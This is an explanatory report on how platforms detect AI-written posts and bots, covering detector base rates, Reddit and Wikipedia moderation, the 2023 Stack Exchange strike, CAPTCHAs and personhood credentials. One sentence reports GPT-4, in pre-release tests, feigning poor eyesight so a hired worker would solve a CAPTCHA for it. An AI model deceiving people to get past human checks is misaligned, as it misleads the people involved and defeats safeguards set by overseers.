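Most people do little better than chance at recognising AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that 4,600 participants in six experiments were right 50–52% of the time at telling whether a person or AI wrote a self-description. In other early research with GPT-3, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. More recent results for ordinary readers are similar. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such research, reports that the 63 university lecturers Fiedler and Döpke tested in 2025 recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones.

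People who often write with LLMs can be much better at spotting AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first asked nine people to judge 60 articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by GPT-4o. The five who regularly used LLMs for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones as AI-written. The four who seldom or never did so caught 57% and mislabeled about half, yet were nearly as confident in their judgments.

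The five regular users then judged 240 more articles, some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of all 300 articles, but individually they were less reliable. One mislabeled 30% of the human-written articles in the Claude round as AI-generated, and another identified only 17% of o1-pro's articles. The five were chosen because they did well, and they read magazine and newspaper articles, so a moderator who uses ChatGPT every day can't assume the same accuracy on three-line comments.

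These readers looked for overused words such as "crucial" and "vibrant", predictable structure, and vaguely optimistic endings. The less experienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

Wikipedia's volunteers have collected many such clues on an advice page called "Signs of AI writing". The page lists exaggerated claims about a subject's importance, vague references to what "experts" think, too much bold type and frequent groups of three. It also lists traces of the chatbot, such as a remark addressed to the user, a blank the user forgot to fill in, or a citation code that works only inside ChatGPT.

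Some of these signs are much stronger than others. An editor who leaves "I hope this helps!" at the end of an article has very probably pasted in a chatbot's reply, but the word "crucial" is weaker evidence because the editor may just like it. Signs based on vocabulary also go out of date as models change and people pick up phrases from them.

Under Wikipedia's 2026 guideline, editors should not judge a text by style alone, but should also check whether it follows the content policies and look at the author's recent edits, heise online reported. Wiki Education's review of the 178 articles Pangram had flagged supports this approach. Only 7% cited sources that didn't exist, but in more than two thirds, staff found claims that the cited sources didn't support. Editors who checked only the tone, or only whether the sources existed, would have missed most of these errors.

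### When most flags are wrong

Even when a detector is fairly accurate, most of the posts it flags can be human-written if AI-written posts are rare. Suppose a forum runs 10,000 posts through a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text.

| AI-written posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 475 | 190 | 71% |
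| 100 (1%) | 95 | 198 | 32% |

The detector is equally accurate in both rows. In the second there are fewer AI posts to find but slightly more human posts to misjudge. If *s* is the share of AI text the detector catches, *f* the share of human text it flags and *π* the share of posts that are AI-written, the share of flags that are correct is:

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If 1% of posts are AI-written, a post that the detector flags has a 32% chance of being AI-written, though a moderator who hears that the detector "has a 2% error rate" might assume the chance is 98%.

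A much lower false-positive rate largely removes the problem. If the detector wrongly flagged only one human post in 10,000, which was Pangram 4's error rate on old web pages, the forum with 100 AI posts would get about one wrong flag and 95 correct ones. It is uncertain whether any detector is that reliable on short comments. Testing only posts that already look suspicious also helps. If half of these are AI-written, about 98% of the original detector's flags will be correct.

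Frequent posters are more likely to be falsely flagged at least once. If the detector's errors were independent, a member who wrote 50 posts without AI would have a 64% chance of at least one false flag. But the errors may not be independent, because one person's style may trigger the detector repeatedly, so several flags on one account are weaker evidence of AI use than they seem.

### How much of Reddit is AI-written

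False positives also distort estimates of how common AI text is. In the example with 1% AI posts, the detector flags 2.9% of all posts, nearly three times the true share.

La Cava and colleagues made one of the largest measurements of machine-generated text on Reddit. They collected about 38 million comments and 4 million posts from 51 popular subreddits, covering 2022 to 2024, and kept only texts of at least 250 tokens. They then ran Fast-DetectGPT and counted a text as machine-generated if the detector gave a probability of at least 99%. They sorted the subreddits into five groups, and these were the highest monthly shares of machine-generated comments in each group.

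| Subreddit | Month | Machine-generated share |
|---|---|---|
| r/teenagers | February 2023 | 8.5% |
| r/malefashionadvice | July 2023 | 7.7% |
| r/askscience | July 2023 | 6.3% |
| r/funny | May 2023 | 3.1% |
| r/politics | September 2023 | 1.3% |

These figures are peaks, and the researchers described machine-generated text as marginal on Reddit overall. Detections rose after ChatGPT's release and were highest in the first months of 2023. About 2% of active users produced all the detected text.

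The shares depend heavily on the method. Lowering the threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimate. The length limit excluded about three quarters of the comments, and people may use LLMs at different rates for long and short comments. The researchers also didn't subtract an estimate of false positives.

In r/teenagers, the detector flagged some comments as machine-generated even before ChatGPT was widely available. These comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation. The researchers suggested that early text generators had written them, but teenagers repeating themselves for fun is at least as good an explanation. If teenagers wrote them, the highest figure in the table may include many false positives.

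Using a different trained detector, La Cava and colleagues estimated that about 2.5% of a sample of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 were AI-written. This estimate covers posts, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure for long comments.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested how well Fast-DetectGPT recognises Reddit text from four LLMs. Given a random pair of texts, one human and one AI, it picks out the AI text 88–97% of the time for posts but only 55–79% for comments. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test included comments as short as 200 characters, so the detector probably did better on the long comments in the other study. Even so, AI text is harder to detect in comments than in posts, and the peaks in the table are all for comments.

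One study compared average detector scores from 2021–22 with those from 2024–25, rather than labelling individual texts. It then compared the change in advice communities, such as r/legaladvice, with the change in hobby communities, such as r/knitting. If the detector always scores knitting posts too high, the error appears in both periods and cancels out. The estimated share of AI-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities.

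This is only a difference between two groups, so AI text may have increased in both by an amount the method can't measure. The researchers found no extra rise in comments on advice communities, but that is weak evidence because even their better detector struggled to recognise comments by two of the four LLMs.

The best recent estimate that corrects for detector errors covers web pages. If a detector flags a share *q* of all texts, the simplest correction is:

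$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

For the forum with 1% AI posts, *q* is 2.93%, and the formula gives the true 1%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version with separate error rates for different kinds of page. From a sample of 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and 2026, they estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate counts pages that an LLM only edited, and the sample included many small business sites, so the figure shouldn't be applied to Reddit. It suggests, though, that estimates from 2023 are out of date.

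### Group judgements on r/RealOrAI

Members of the subreddit r/RealOrAI try together to determine whether images, videos and audio clips are real. In some posts the submitter already knows the answer and challenges the others to guess. A bot summarises the comments after twelve hours as a score between "real" and "AI", and asks the submitter for the answer.

For *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (2026), Elmas collected 7,945 posts from a subreddit where members judge whether media is real or AI-generated. Only 285 posts had both an answer and a group score. The group was right about 72% of these, while calling everything real would have been right 58% of the time. Members judged 55 of the 166 real items (a third) to be AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI items. They mistook real items for AI more often over the year as they grew more suspicious.

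Individual commenters who gave reasons were right about 66% of the time. When at least four of them gave a clear verdict on the same item, the majority was right 85% of the time, but that figure comes from only 27 posts. One member who finds the original source can also settle the matter for everyone. Only 4% of individual comments that gave reasons mentioned tracing an item to its source, compared with 21% of the bot's summaries of the discussions.

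None of these percentages applies to text. Members looked for misshapen hands, impossible shadows and voices out of sync with lips, which have no equivalent in text. A search may find the original of a photograph, but a newly written comment usually has no earlier copy, whether a person or an LLM wrote it. The submitters also chose items to test the group, so the mix was unlike that of an ordinary feed.

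Combining opinions may still help with text, as it did for the five experienced readers in the experiment by Russell and colleagues. But those readers judged separately, while forum members can read each other's comments first. If the first reply to a post is "this is ChatGPT", later commenters who agree may not have reached that opinion independently. Growing suspicion could also lead forum members to accuse more human writers, although Elmas's data can't show whether it does.

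## How moderators act on suspected AI posts

Moderators who see a high detector score, or a complaint that a post sounds like ChatGPT, have to decide what to do, usually without proof either way. Most are unpaid and have other reports waiting.

### From the report to the appeal

If a member of a cooking subreddit reports the blender employee's recommendation as AI-written, the comment goes into a queue that only moderators see. They can read the comment and its thread, and check the account's age and karma. Reddit lets users hide their posting history from other members, but moderators can see it for a limited time after someone posts in their community. Moderators have complained that bot farms use hidden profiles to conceal coordinated posting, according to PPC Land (2026). Members are less likely to report an account if they can't see that it praises the same blender in other subreddits.

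The moderator then has roughly four choices, and each has a different cost if the suspicion is wrong.

| Choice | If an LLM wrote the comment | If the author wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | Members go on reading and answering it | No harm done |
| Ask the author | The author may admit it, deny it or not reply | The author may feel insulted |
| Remove it | The author can post another | The author loses a comment and may not know why |
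| Ban the author | The author needs another account to continue | The community loses a real member |

Asking the poster takes little effort, but the answer may not help. The employee could say "I wrote it myself", or paste the moderator's question about the blender into ChatGPT and reply with its answer.

If a moderator removes a comment without a message, the author may not realise that nobody else can see it. In March 2026, Reddit made it easier for moderators to give a reason by adding AI-suggested removal reasons (PiunikaWeb, 2026). It has since tested automatic notices for posts that moderators removed without explanation. The notices don't give a reason, and the trial excluded comments and anything AutoModerator removed, according to Releasebot.

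A member banned from a subreddit can appeal by writing back to its moderators, so the people who imposed the ban usually hear the appeal. On Wikipedia, a different administrator normally reviews a request to lift a block. In either case, innocent authors have little proof to offer. They may have earlier drafts of a long post written in a word processor, but not of a three-sentence comment typed straight into the comment box.

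### What moderators said in interviews

For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2025), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023. Together, the moderators oversaw more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million members. The researchers chose communities that restricted AI, so the answers don't represent Reddit as a whole.

Ten of the moderators worried that AI posts would harm relations between members, and nine said the posts were not good enough for their communities. A moderator of r/changemyview said members can't change someone's view if the post contains only ChatGPT's view. Eight had seen malicious uses, such as promotional posts on r/CryptoCurrency disguised as a member's research into a coin. One moderator of r/explainlikeimfive said AI posts were far from the most common reason for removal but were the most threatening, because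 they were hard to detect.

Twelve of the 15 moderators looked for patterns in the content. Six also considered the account, for instance whether a post read very differently from the same person's replies. Four compared posts with the way regular members write, and four relied on their knowledge of the subject. For example, a moderator of r/museum, a forum for paintings, would be suspicious of a 16th-century French academic painter nobody had heard of.

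Six moderators pasted posts into AI detectors, though most had little faith in them. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where members write short stories, said one detector had flagged every poem as AI. This moderator had also tested a bot that would run detectors on all new posts, but never put it into use. On r/changemyview, moderators treated a detector as one of several checks and always tried to talk to the author.

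Checking suspected AI posts takes time. AI answers tend to be long, and a moderator of r/AskHistorians said moderators have to read them to the end before judging them. On r/explainlikeimfive, moderators sometimes watched an account for a while before banning it, to avoid punishing someone who hadn't used AI. Seven moderators relied on members to help find suspicious posts. But members also accuse each other wrongly, and a moderator of a political subreddit counted such accusations as incivility, which adds to moderators' work.

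Seven moderators said AI posts had become less common after their communities made rules about them. Nobody counted the posts independently, and moderators know only about the ones they notice. A moderator of r/news, whose remark gave the study its title, assumed they were missing a lot of AI posts.

Moderators also seldom learn when they have mistaken a person's writing for AI. If they ban an innocent newcomer who leaves without appealing, the ban looks the same to them as a correct one. This may help explain why most of the 15 moderators were confident in their methods. Lloyd and colleagues found this confidence concerning, because earlier research suggests that people suspect some groups of using AI more than others, and most of the moderators seemed unaware that their judgements might be biased.

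### The Stack Exchange strike

In 2023 Stack Exchange, the company that runs Stack Overflow and its sister sites, told its volunteer moderators that they were making too many such mistakes. By spring, moderators enforcing the ban on ChatGPT answers had suspended many accounts. On 29 May the company privately instructed moderators across the network to stop most suspensions for AI use, and published a version of the instruction the next day.

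The public version required very strong evidence before a suspension. Moderators couldn't rely on guesses from writing style and behaviour, because the company couldn't confirm that these signs identified AI text. The moderators said the private version also stopped them from removing most AI-written answers. The company didn't publish that version at the time, so other users couldn't compare the two.

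Stack Exchange based its case on false positives. Philippe Beaudette, its vice-president of community, told reporters that the detectors moderators had been using had an alarmingly high false-positive rate, and that their use had coincided with a steep rise in suspensions of people who had contributed little or nothing before. Staff also published an analysis of the drafts that the site's editor saves while someone types. An answer pasted in one go leaves few drafts. By this measure, pasted answers had surged after ChatGPT's release and then fallen a long way, and the company concluded that moderators were suspending too many people.

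Moderators replied that they had never relied on detectors alone. They also compared an answer with the author's earlier writing, checked how quickly the account was producing long answers, and looked for the kinds of mistakes ChatGPT made. They objected to the draft analysis too, because some people write answers in another program and paste them in, while others paste in ChatGPT's answer and edit it on the site, which creates drafts.

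On 5 June 2023 moderators and other users began a strike. In an open letter, they called the instruction a near-total ban on moderating AI-generated content and said it would let false information spread. They also complained that the company had overridden the communities' decisions without proper consultation. The company said early on that 11% of moderators were taking part. More than a thousand people eventually signed the letter, most of them ordinary users.

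The strikers stopped handling reports and closing or deleting posts. Volunteers also switched off SmokeDetector, a bot that searched the whole network for spam. During the strike, users gained another grievance when they learned that the company had stopped publishing its regular copies of the sites' content.

The strike ended in early August, after about two months. Under an interim policy, moderators could again remove AI-written posts and suspend their authors, using signs that they and the company had agreed on. The signs stayed largely private so that people couldn't learn to avoid them. The company also agreed to keep publishing the data and to consult moderators before making major changes to the policies they enforce.

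#### Who had the better evidence

The company was right that the detectors available in early 2023 made many mistakes. They were particularly unreliable on short texts, and Stack Overflow answers often contain only a few sentences mixed with code.

Its evidence about the moderators was weaker. Suspensions of new contributors would rise if moderators were punishing innocent newcomers, but also if ChatGPT had attracted people who had never been able to answer programming questions before and moderators were catching them.

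The moderators' claim that several signs together are better than a detector is sound in principle. Suppose there is an even chance that a reported answer came from an LLM. Each new sign changes the odds according to how much more common it is with AI answers than with human ones:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{human})}$$

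If a poor detector flags 80% of AI answers and 20% of human ones, a flag raises the odds that an answer is AI-generated from 1:1 to 4:1, so one flagged author in five is innocent. If the account also posted five long answers in ten minutes, which 30% of people who paste AI answers do but only 1% of other people do, the odds rise to 120:1.

Multiplying the numbers like this is valid only if the signs are independent. A formal, repetitive style may both trigger the detector and make a moderator suspicious. The moderator's impression then adds much less evidence than it seems to, and someone who simply writes that way could be suspended on what looks like two pieces of evidence. The moderators' case was therefore stronger when they used posting speed than when they used style.

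Neither side published the most useful test, which would have measured how accurately moderators could identify AI-generated answers. The company could have shown moderators a mix of answers from before ChatGPT and answers it had generated with AI, all with realistic account histories, and counted their mistakes. Without such a test, outsiders could not tell how many of the suspended people were innocent.

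### Judging the post by its defects

Moderators can sometimes remove a post for poor quality without deciding whether AI wrote it. Wikipedia's volunteers have done this since late 2023, when Ilyas Lebleu and other editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, more than two years before the English Wikipedia banned AI-written article text. The project's stated purpose was to check whether AI-generated contributions were acceptable and to repair or remove those that weren't.

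One long Wikipedia article described Amberlisihar, an Ottoman fortress that never existed. Another, about a beetle, cited real but unrelated French and German publications; the French one was about crabs. An editor who checked the sources could delete the text without showing that an LLM wrote it, because Wikipedia doesn't accept invented facts or irrelevant citations from people either.

The August 2025 rule on quick deletion also relies largely on defects that anyone can check. It covers articles with references that don't exist or plainly don't fit, and articles that still contain a chatbot's remarks to its user. Administrators are much more likely to agree on whether a cited book exists than on whether a paragraph sounds like ChatGPT.

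Checking sources still takes work, and it suits an encyclopedia better than a discussion forum. Comments on r/changemyview, for example, don't need references. A well-written LLM comment there may have no defect except that it isn't the poster's own view, which is what the community objects to.

Some defects are also hard to put into a rule. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 answer posts from five subreddits where people support one another in recovering from opioid use. The dataset contained 17,341 posts written between 2018 and 2021. The researchers never posted the replies. They compiled a list of the communities' norms from written rules, comments that members had voted up or down, and 61 earlier papers. Another LLM then judged whether each reply followed these norms, and three of the researchers with relevant expertise looked for possible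 harm.

GPT-4 followed many of the norms. About 85% of its replies avoided overloading the reader with information, and 60% offered reassurance. But about 35% broke the norm against telling people what to do, and 40% didn't match what the person had asked for.

Even replies that followed a norm could be inappropriate. Some gave a distressed person too much validation and others too little, and the experts thought certain replies might delay a decision the person needed to make. An LLM reply that begins "I've been there" appears to follow the norm of sharing one's own experience, but an LLM has never been through withdrawal.

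A moderator could remove a reply that recommends a dose of medication, since that breaks a written rule. Removing a reply for being slightly too reassuring would be much harder to justify, particularly when members write such replies too. Mittal and colleagues call outright bans and compulsory disclosure impractical and hope communities will adapt their norms instead. But their results could also support a ban, because judging each reply for subtle harm takes more time and expertise than removing it for being AI-written. GPT-4 is an old model, so current models might do better on the same posts.

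### Judging the account by its conduct

Moderators can also avoid having to prove authorship by looking at what an account does. Moderators of a biohacking subreddit told 404 Media that companies selling peptides and hormone treatments were covertly promoting themselves there so that chatbots would pick up the posts (*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). If ten accounts recommend the same supplier and do little else, the moderators can ban them for spam without determining whether AI wrote the posts.

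This evidence is harder to dispute than an impression of style, and it doesn't count against an honest member who writes formally. But it takes time to accumulate, and a patient marketer can surround each advertisement with months of ordinary comments, which are easy to write with an LLM. The r/news moderator described an influence operation whose accounts had built up karma through automated comments.

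Acting on conduct also depends on an independent moderator noticing it. Shanzila Ahmed, whose agency ReachLLM helps brands get mentioned by chatbots, told Bloomberg that some customers had benefited from creating and moderating subreddits. In such a subreddit, the moderator who would handle complaints about covert marketing works with the marketers.

### What Reddit's removal figures measure

Reddit's own systems can act in those subreddits too, and they use information that moderators don't have. In July 2026 the company said it was using LLMs to find coordinated fake behaviour that older software had missed, and checking accounts for suspicious signs as soon as someone created them. It reported these results:

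| Reported figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| About 25,000 spam posts and comments caught a day | How many it missed, and how many were not spam |
| 23 million views of spam prevented a day | How Reddit estimated views that never happened |
| Nearly 2 million inauthentic votes cancelled a day | How many genuine votes it cancelled |
| Users' exposure to spam down 20% | How Reddit recognised the spam that users still saw |

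The first and last figures are for January to March 2026. Bloomberg compared the exposure figure with the same months a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* compared it with the previous three months, which would mean much faster progress. PPC Land reported that Huffman gave the figures for views and votes in June, so they don't show the effect of anything Reddit introduced in July.

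A higher count of caught spam can mean better detection or more spam. Reddit said its tools had improved and that spam hadn't grown much overall. The exposure figure is more useful than the count because it concerns what users see, but it presumably misses stealth advertisements that fool both the software and the readers, so a successful campaign could leave it unchanged.

None of these numbers measures how many posts were AI-written, because a person can write spam by hand and an honest member can post an LLM's answer without spamming.

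Reddit says it removes roughly 100,000 accounts every day. PPC Land corrected its own report to clarify that this figure described a long-running operation, not an increase. Reddit often removes the accounts before anyone sees their posts, so many may be disposable accounts that a program created in bulk. One spammer can account for a thousand removals, so the figure gives little idea of how many separate operators Reddit has stopped.

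Reddit gave no error rate with the figure. If 1% of the removals were mistakes, Reddit would be shutting out 1,000 people a day. To estimate the error rate, an outsider would need to know how many people appealed and how many got their accounts back, though even those numbers would exclude anyone who gave up.

Removal may not change a marketer's behaviour much. Ahmed said that ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's posts within a day, and that Reddit had removed some of those same posts. The agency kept publishing new posts to replace the ones it lost. Volunteer community moderators still do much of the work, making more than 52% of all post and comment removals in the second half of 2025.

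### Rules Hub

In August 2026, Reddit announced Rules Hub, a tool that uses LLMs to help apply communities' own rules. It checks whether a post breaks the intent of a rule that moderators have written in ordinary language, whereas AutoModerator, the older tool, mostly matches words and patterns. For example, if a subreddit forbids advertising, its moderators might set AutoModerator to hold any comment containing "discount code". That would catch a member complaining about discount codes but miss an advertisement disguised as a blender recommendation.

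*Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes how moderators control Reddit's AI rule enforcement. They choose whether a suspected violation goes into their queue, stays hidden until they review it or is removed automatically. They can test a rule on old posts before switching it on, and a log records the reason for each action. The log could help with appeals because a moderator can check the stated reason against the post, although a decision can be wrong even when its explanation is plausible.

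Moderators from more than 700 communities, under 1% of the more than 100,000 on Reddit, tested Rules Hub. That figure doesn't measure the tool's accuracy. Reddit made Rules Hub available to new subreddits first and said it wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated ones. According to The Next Web, Reddit also promised not to change existing enforcement until moderators had helped test the replacements. One moderator objected that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules, the design company ZURB reported on its blog.

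*LLM-Mod* (2024), an earlier experiment, shows why both wrongful flags and missed violations need measuring. It tested an LLM on 744 posts from nine subreddits. The model correctly cleared 92.3% of the posts that broke no rule, but it was poor at recognising those that did. On a subreddit with 1,000 acceptable posts a day, it would wrongly flag 77 of them. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result is little evidence of how accurate Rules Hub is. Reddit would have to publish its own results to show that.

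Rules Hub is better suited to AI rules about a post's content than to rules against AI-written text. It could reasonably judge whether an answer addresses the question or whether a recommendation reads like an advertisement, because the evidence is in the post. But neither an LLM nor a moderator can see from the finished text how someone produced it. Moderators who set Rules Hub to remove suspected AI text automatically would be using it as a detector. Testing the rule on posts from before ChatGPT would at least show them how often it flags posts by people who couldn't have used ChatGPT.

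## Checks that an account belongs to a person

A platform that suspects an account is a bot can ask its user to do something that is hard for programs, so it doesn't have to judge the wording of the account's posts. Depending on the method, passing may show that someone controls a device, that a person is present, that this person hasn't enrolled before, or who the person legally is.

### Why CAPTCHAs are no longer enough

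Researchers developed the CAPTCHA in the early 2000s, when programs were bad at reading distorted letters. The user typed the letters shown in a picture, and the site took a correct answer as a sign that the user was a person. Later versions asked people to rotate an image or slide a puzzle piece into place. Sites still use CAPTCHAs. X, for example, may lock an account that seems automated until the user passes one.

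Spammers got round CAPTCHAs before AI could solve them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that a bot can forward the puzzle to a paid worker, who solves it for a fraction of a cent. The worker has no other connection with the account. In tests before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model pretended to have poor eyesight so that a hired worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it.

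AI agents have since begun to solve the puzzles themselves. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested them on 20 kinds of CAPTCHA, including sliders, counting tasks and pictures to click in the right order. The best agents scored 53 percentage points below people. *CaptchaMind* (2026) puts their success rate on that test at about 40%. These agents date from spring 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

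Even 40% may be enough for a bot that can try again. If an agent solves a share *p* of puzzles and its attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in *k* attempts is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A bot that has a 40% chance of solving each puzzle has a 92% chance of solving at least one in five attempts. A site could allow only one attempt, but people solved about 93% of the puzzles, so it would turn away roughly one person in fifteen. Harder puzzles would exclude more people, and blind users can't pass a picture-based check unless the site offers an alternative.

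### What the newer checks prove

| Check | What a pass shows | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent by email | Control of a mailbox | Free addresses |
| Code sent by text message | Control of a phone number | Virtual numbers |
| Passkey | Control of a device, usually by someone who can unlock it | One device can hold passkeys for many accounts |
| Liveness check | Presence of a person at a camera | AI-generated video, or a paid stand-in |
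| World ID | Possession of an ID issued to someone who hadn't enrolled before | Renting somebody else's ID |
| Identity document with a selfie | Legal identity | Faked or bought photographs |

Email and phone checks mainly make accounts more expensive. X asks contributors to Community Notes, its system for adding context to posts, for a unique phone number to discourage people from creating many fake accounts. Some sites charge a fee or ask for a credit card instead. Fees are hardest on people with little money, and a profitable spammer can pay them. Virtual cards weaken the credit card check.

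A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys that replaces a password. The user's device keeps one key secret and gives the other to the site. To check the user, the site sends a random number. The user unlocks the device with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, and the device signs the number with the secret key. The site verifies the signature but never receives the face or fingerprint. Some software can hold a passkey and sign without anyone touching a device, so the check is weaker unless the site requires particular hardware.

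In October 2026, X said it might require accounts with unusual or automated-looking activity to complete a liveness check, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). The user typically has to move in front of a camera. Passing doesn't by itself show that each account belongs to a different person, because one person could pass for fifty accounts unless the platform kept and compared the faces.

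World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tries to ensure that each person enrolls only once. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes its Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises before World issues an ID. Checking for duplicates means comparing each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, so the risk of a false match grows with enrollment. If the system wrongly matches two people in a fraction *f* of comparisons and *N* people have enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is about *Nf* when *Nf* is small. World had verified 6 million people by July 2024. At a hypothetical error rate of one in a billion, it would then have wrongly rejected about 0.6% of newcomers.

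A document check can establish a legal identity, which is more than a forum needs if it is only checking that an account belongs to a person. The check can also fail, because AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and people have sold photographs of themselves with their passports.

### How a credential can prove personhood without a name

A personhood credential is a digital certificate that shows its holder is a person and reveals nothing else about them. Adler and Hitzig's proposal has two main requirements. An issuer, such as a government office, must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to trace where the holder uses it, even if the issuer and the websites compare records.

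Adler and colleagues don't commit to one technical design. A common one works like this:

1. A person shows the issuer evidence that is hard to fake remotely, such as a passport, and the issuer checks that it hasn't given this person a credential before.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number, *s*. The issuer signs a disguised version of it, so it certifies the number without seeing it.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone combines *s* with the forum's name to produce a code.
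4. The phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing beyond that. Here the statement is that the code comes from a secret number with the issuer's signature.
5. The forum checks the proof and looks for an existing account with the same code. If there is none, it opens the account.

The code is the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

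$$c = F(s, \text{forum})$$

If the same person tries to join again, the phone produces the same code and the forum rejects it. The phone produces a different code for another forum, and nobody without *s* can connect the two codes. The forum can also ban a code, which stops the person from coming back with the same credential.

A forum that wants to let people keep separate accounts, such as one for work and one for a medical problem, can add a counter to the function and accept values from 1 to *k*. Each credential then gives its holder *k* accounts that nobody can link. If the forum accepts *m* issuers, one person can have at most *mk* accounts. With four issuers and three accounts per credential, the limit is twelve, which is more than some forums would like but far fewer than the thousands a spammer can open with email addresses. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers because a single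 one would have too much power over who can take part online.

The scheme rests on two assumptions made in 2024, that AI can't appear in person and that it can't forge modern cryptography. The second fails if someone learns to break the algorithm in use, so an issuer has to be able to replace it. The scheme also depends on honest issuers, since a corrupt one could create credentials for people who don't exist.

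World ID is the best-known system of this kind. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later paper on designing such systems for users, describes an approach that combines iris patterns with zero-knowledge proofs. In October 2026, Zoom's business customers became able to use World ID to prove that someone in a video meeting isn't a deepfake. Torpey pointed out that some of the first firms to try it, or their crypto arms, had also bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is limited evidence of demand. Several contributors to the 2024 proposal worked at OpenAI, which Altman also runs. But the proposal endorses no specific system, and it warns that issuers with their own cryptocurrency may have complicated financial ties to users.

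### Reddit's human verification

Reddit's March 2026 scheme is much simpler. It asks for proof only from suspicious accounts, such as those that seem to use automation tools or behave unusually. Huffman said such requests would be rare, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

Reddit started with passkeys and Face ID, Apple's face recognition, both of which work on the user's device. It was also considering World ID. CyberInsider reported that government ID is a last resort. An account that fails a check may face restrictions.

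In the announcement quoted by Slashdot, Huffman promised to confirm that a person was behind an account, "not who that person is". According to Help Net Security, Reddit shouldn't learn the user's identity, and an outside company that carries out a check shouldn't learn the user's Reddit name or activity. A company that knew both the identity and the Reddit name could connect a real name to years of posts.

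Eight months later, Reddit doesn't appear to have published how many accounts it has checked, how many passed, or how many of the accounts it restricted belonged to people. The last two numbers would matter more than the first. Suppose Reddit checks 400 accounts, 300 run by spam bots and 100 by people. Ninety of the people pass, and so do 60 of the bots, because their operators answer the request themselves.

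| | People | Spam bots | Share that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 90 | 60 | 40% |
| Restricted | 10 | 240 | 96% |

In this example the restrictions are fairly accurate, but passing the check is weak evidence that an account belongs to a person. Reddit would be unwise to treat an account as human permanently because someone once unlocked a phone.

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) criticised Reddit for checking only accounts it already suspects. A marketer can buy an old account with an ordinary history, which Reddit may never check. Upvotes cost about two cents each, so Novaknown estimated that about 40 cents would make a planted post visible enough for chatbots to quote. Checking everyone would catch more of these accounts, but it would bother hundreds of millions of people. If the check were only a passkey, it might not even work,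 since the buyer can unlock a phone too.

In October, Reddit also announced that people would have to log in to read the site, partly to reduce scraping and automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). A login doesn't prove that a reader is a person, but it gives Reddit more behaviour to examine. The requirement burdens people who used to read without an account.

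### What happened to Digg

A new site has no old accounts to help it tell regular members from bots. Digg, where users submitted links and voted on them, opened in 2004. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. According to Gizmodo's *Remember Digg?*, they relaunched it in January 2026 after promising a "human-centered alternative" to other platforms. It shut down two months later and laid off much of its staff.

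Justin Mezzell, then Digg's chief executive, gave the reasons in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026). Spammers had noticed that links from Digg could still improve a page's Google ranking, the same incentive that brought spambots to web forums twenty years earlier. Bots arrived within hours of the launch. Digg used its own tools and those of outside companies to ban tens of thousands of accounts, but Mezzell wrote that "None of it was enough" to make the votes and comments trustworthy.

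Mezzell's second reason was that Digg had underestimated people's loyalty to the communities they already belonged to. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) also reported that the company had failed to find a market against established platforms. This problem and the bots probably made each other worse. If 20,000 bots join a site with 20,000 real members, half of its accounts are bots, but on a site with two million real members, only about 1% are. Digg didn't publish its number of real members, so outsiders can't tell which problem did more damage. It also didn't say whether it had asked users to prove they were people, so its failure is weak evidence about human verification.

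Rose returned full-time in April, and Digg reopened about two months after the shutdown as a collection of AI news. 9to5Mac reported that it now chooses stories by analysing what people post about them on X, and that it follows about a thousand leading voices in AI. Spammers can no longer push a link up the page by opening Digg accounts and voting for it. But ordinary users have lost their votes too, so Digg has become a different kind of site more than it has solved its bot problem.

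### Pasted text, rented accounts and people who don't verify

The employee who pastes in the blender recommendation could pass every check in the first table, not just Reddit's. A "verified human" badge might make the recommendation more convincing if readers took it to mean that a person had written it. A uniqueness check would still prevent the employee from posing as more than one satisfied customer.

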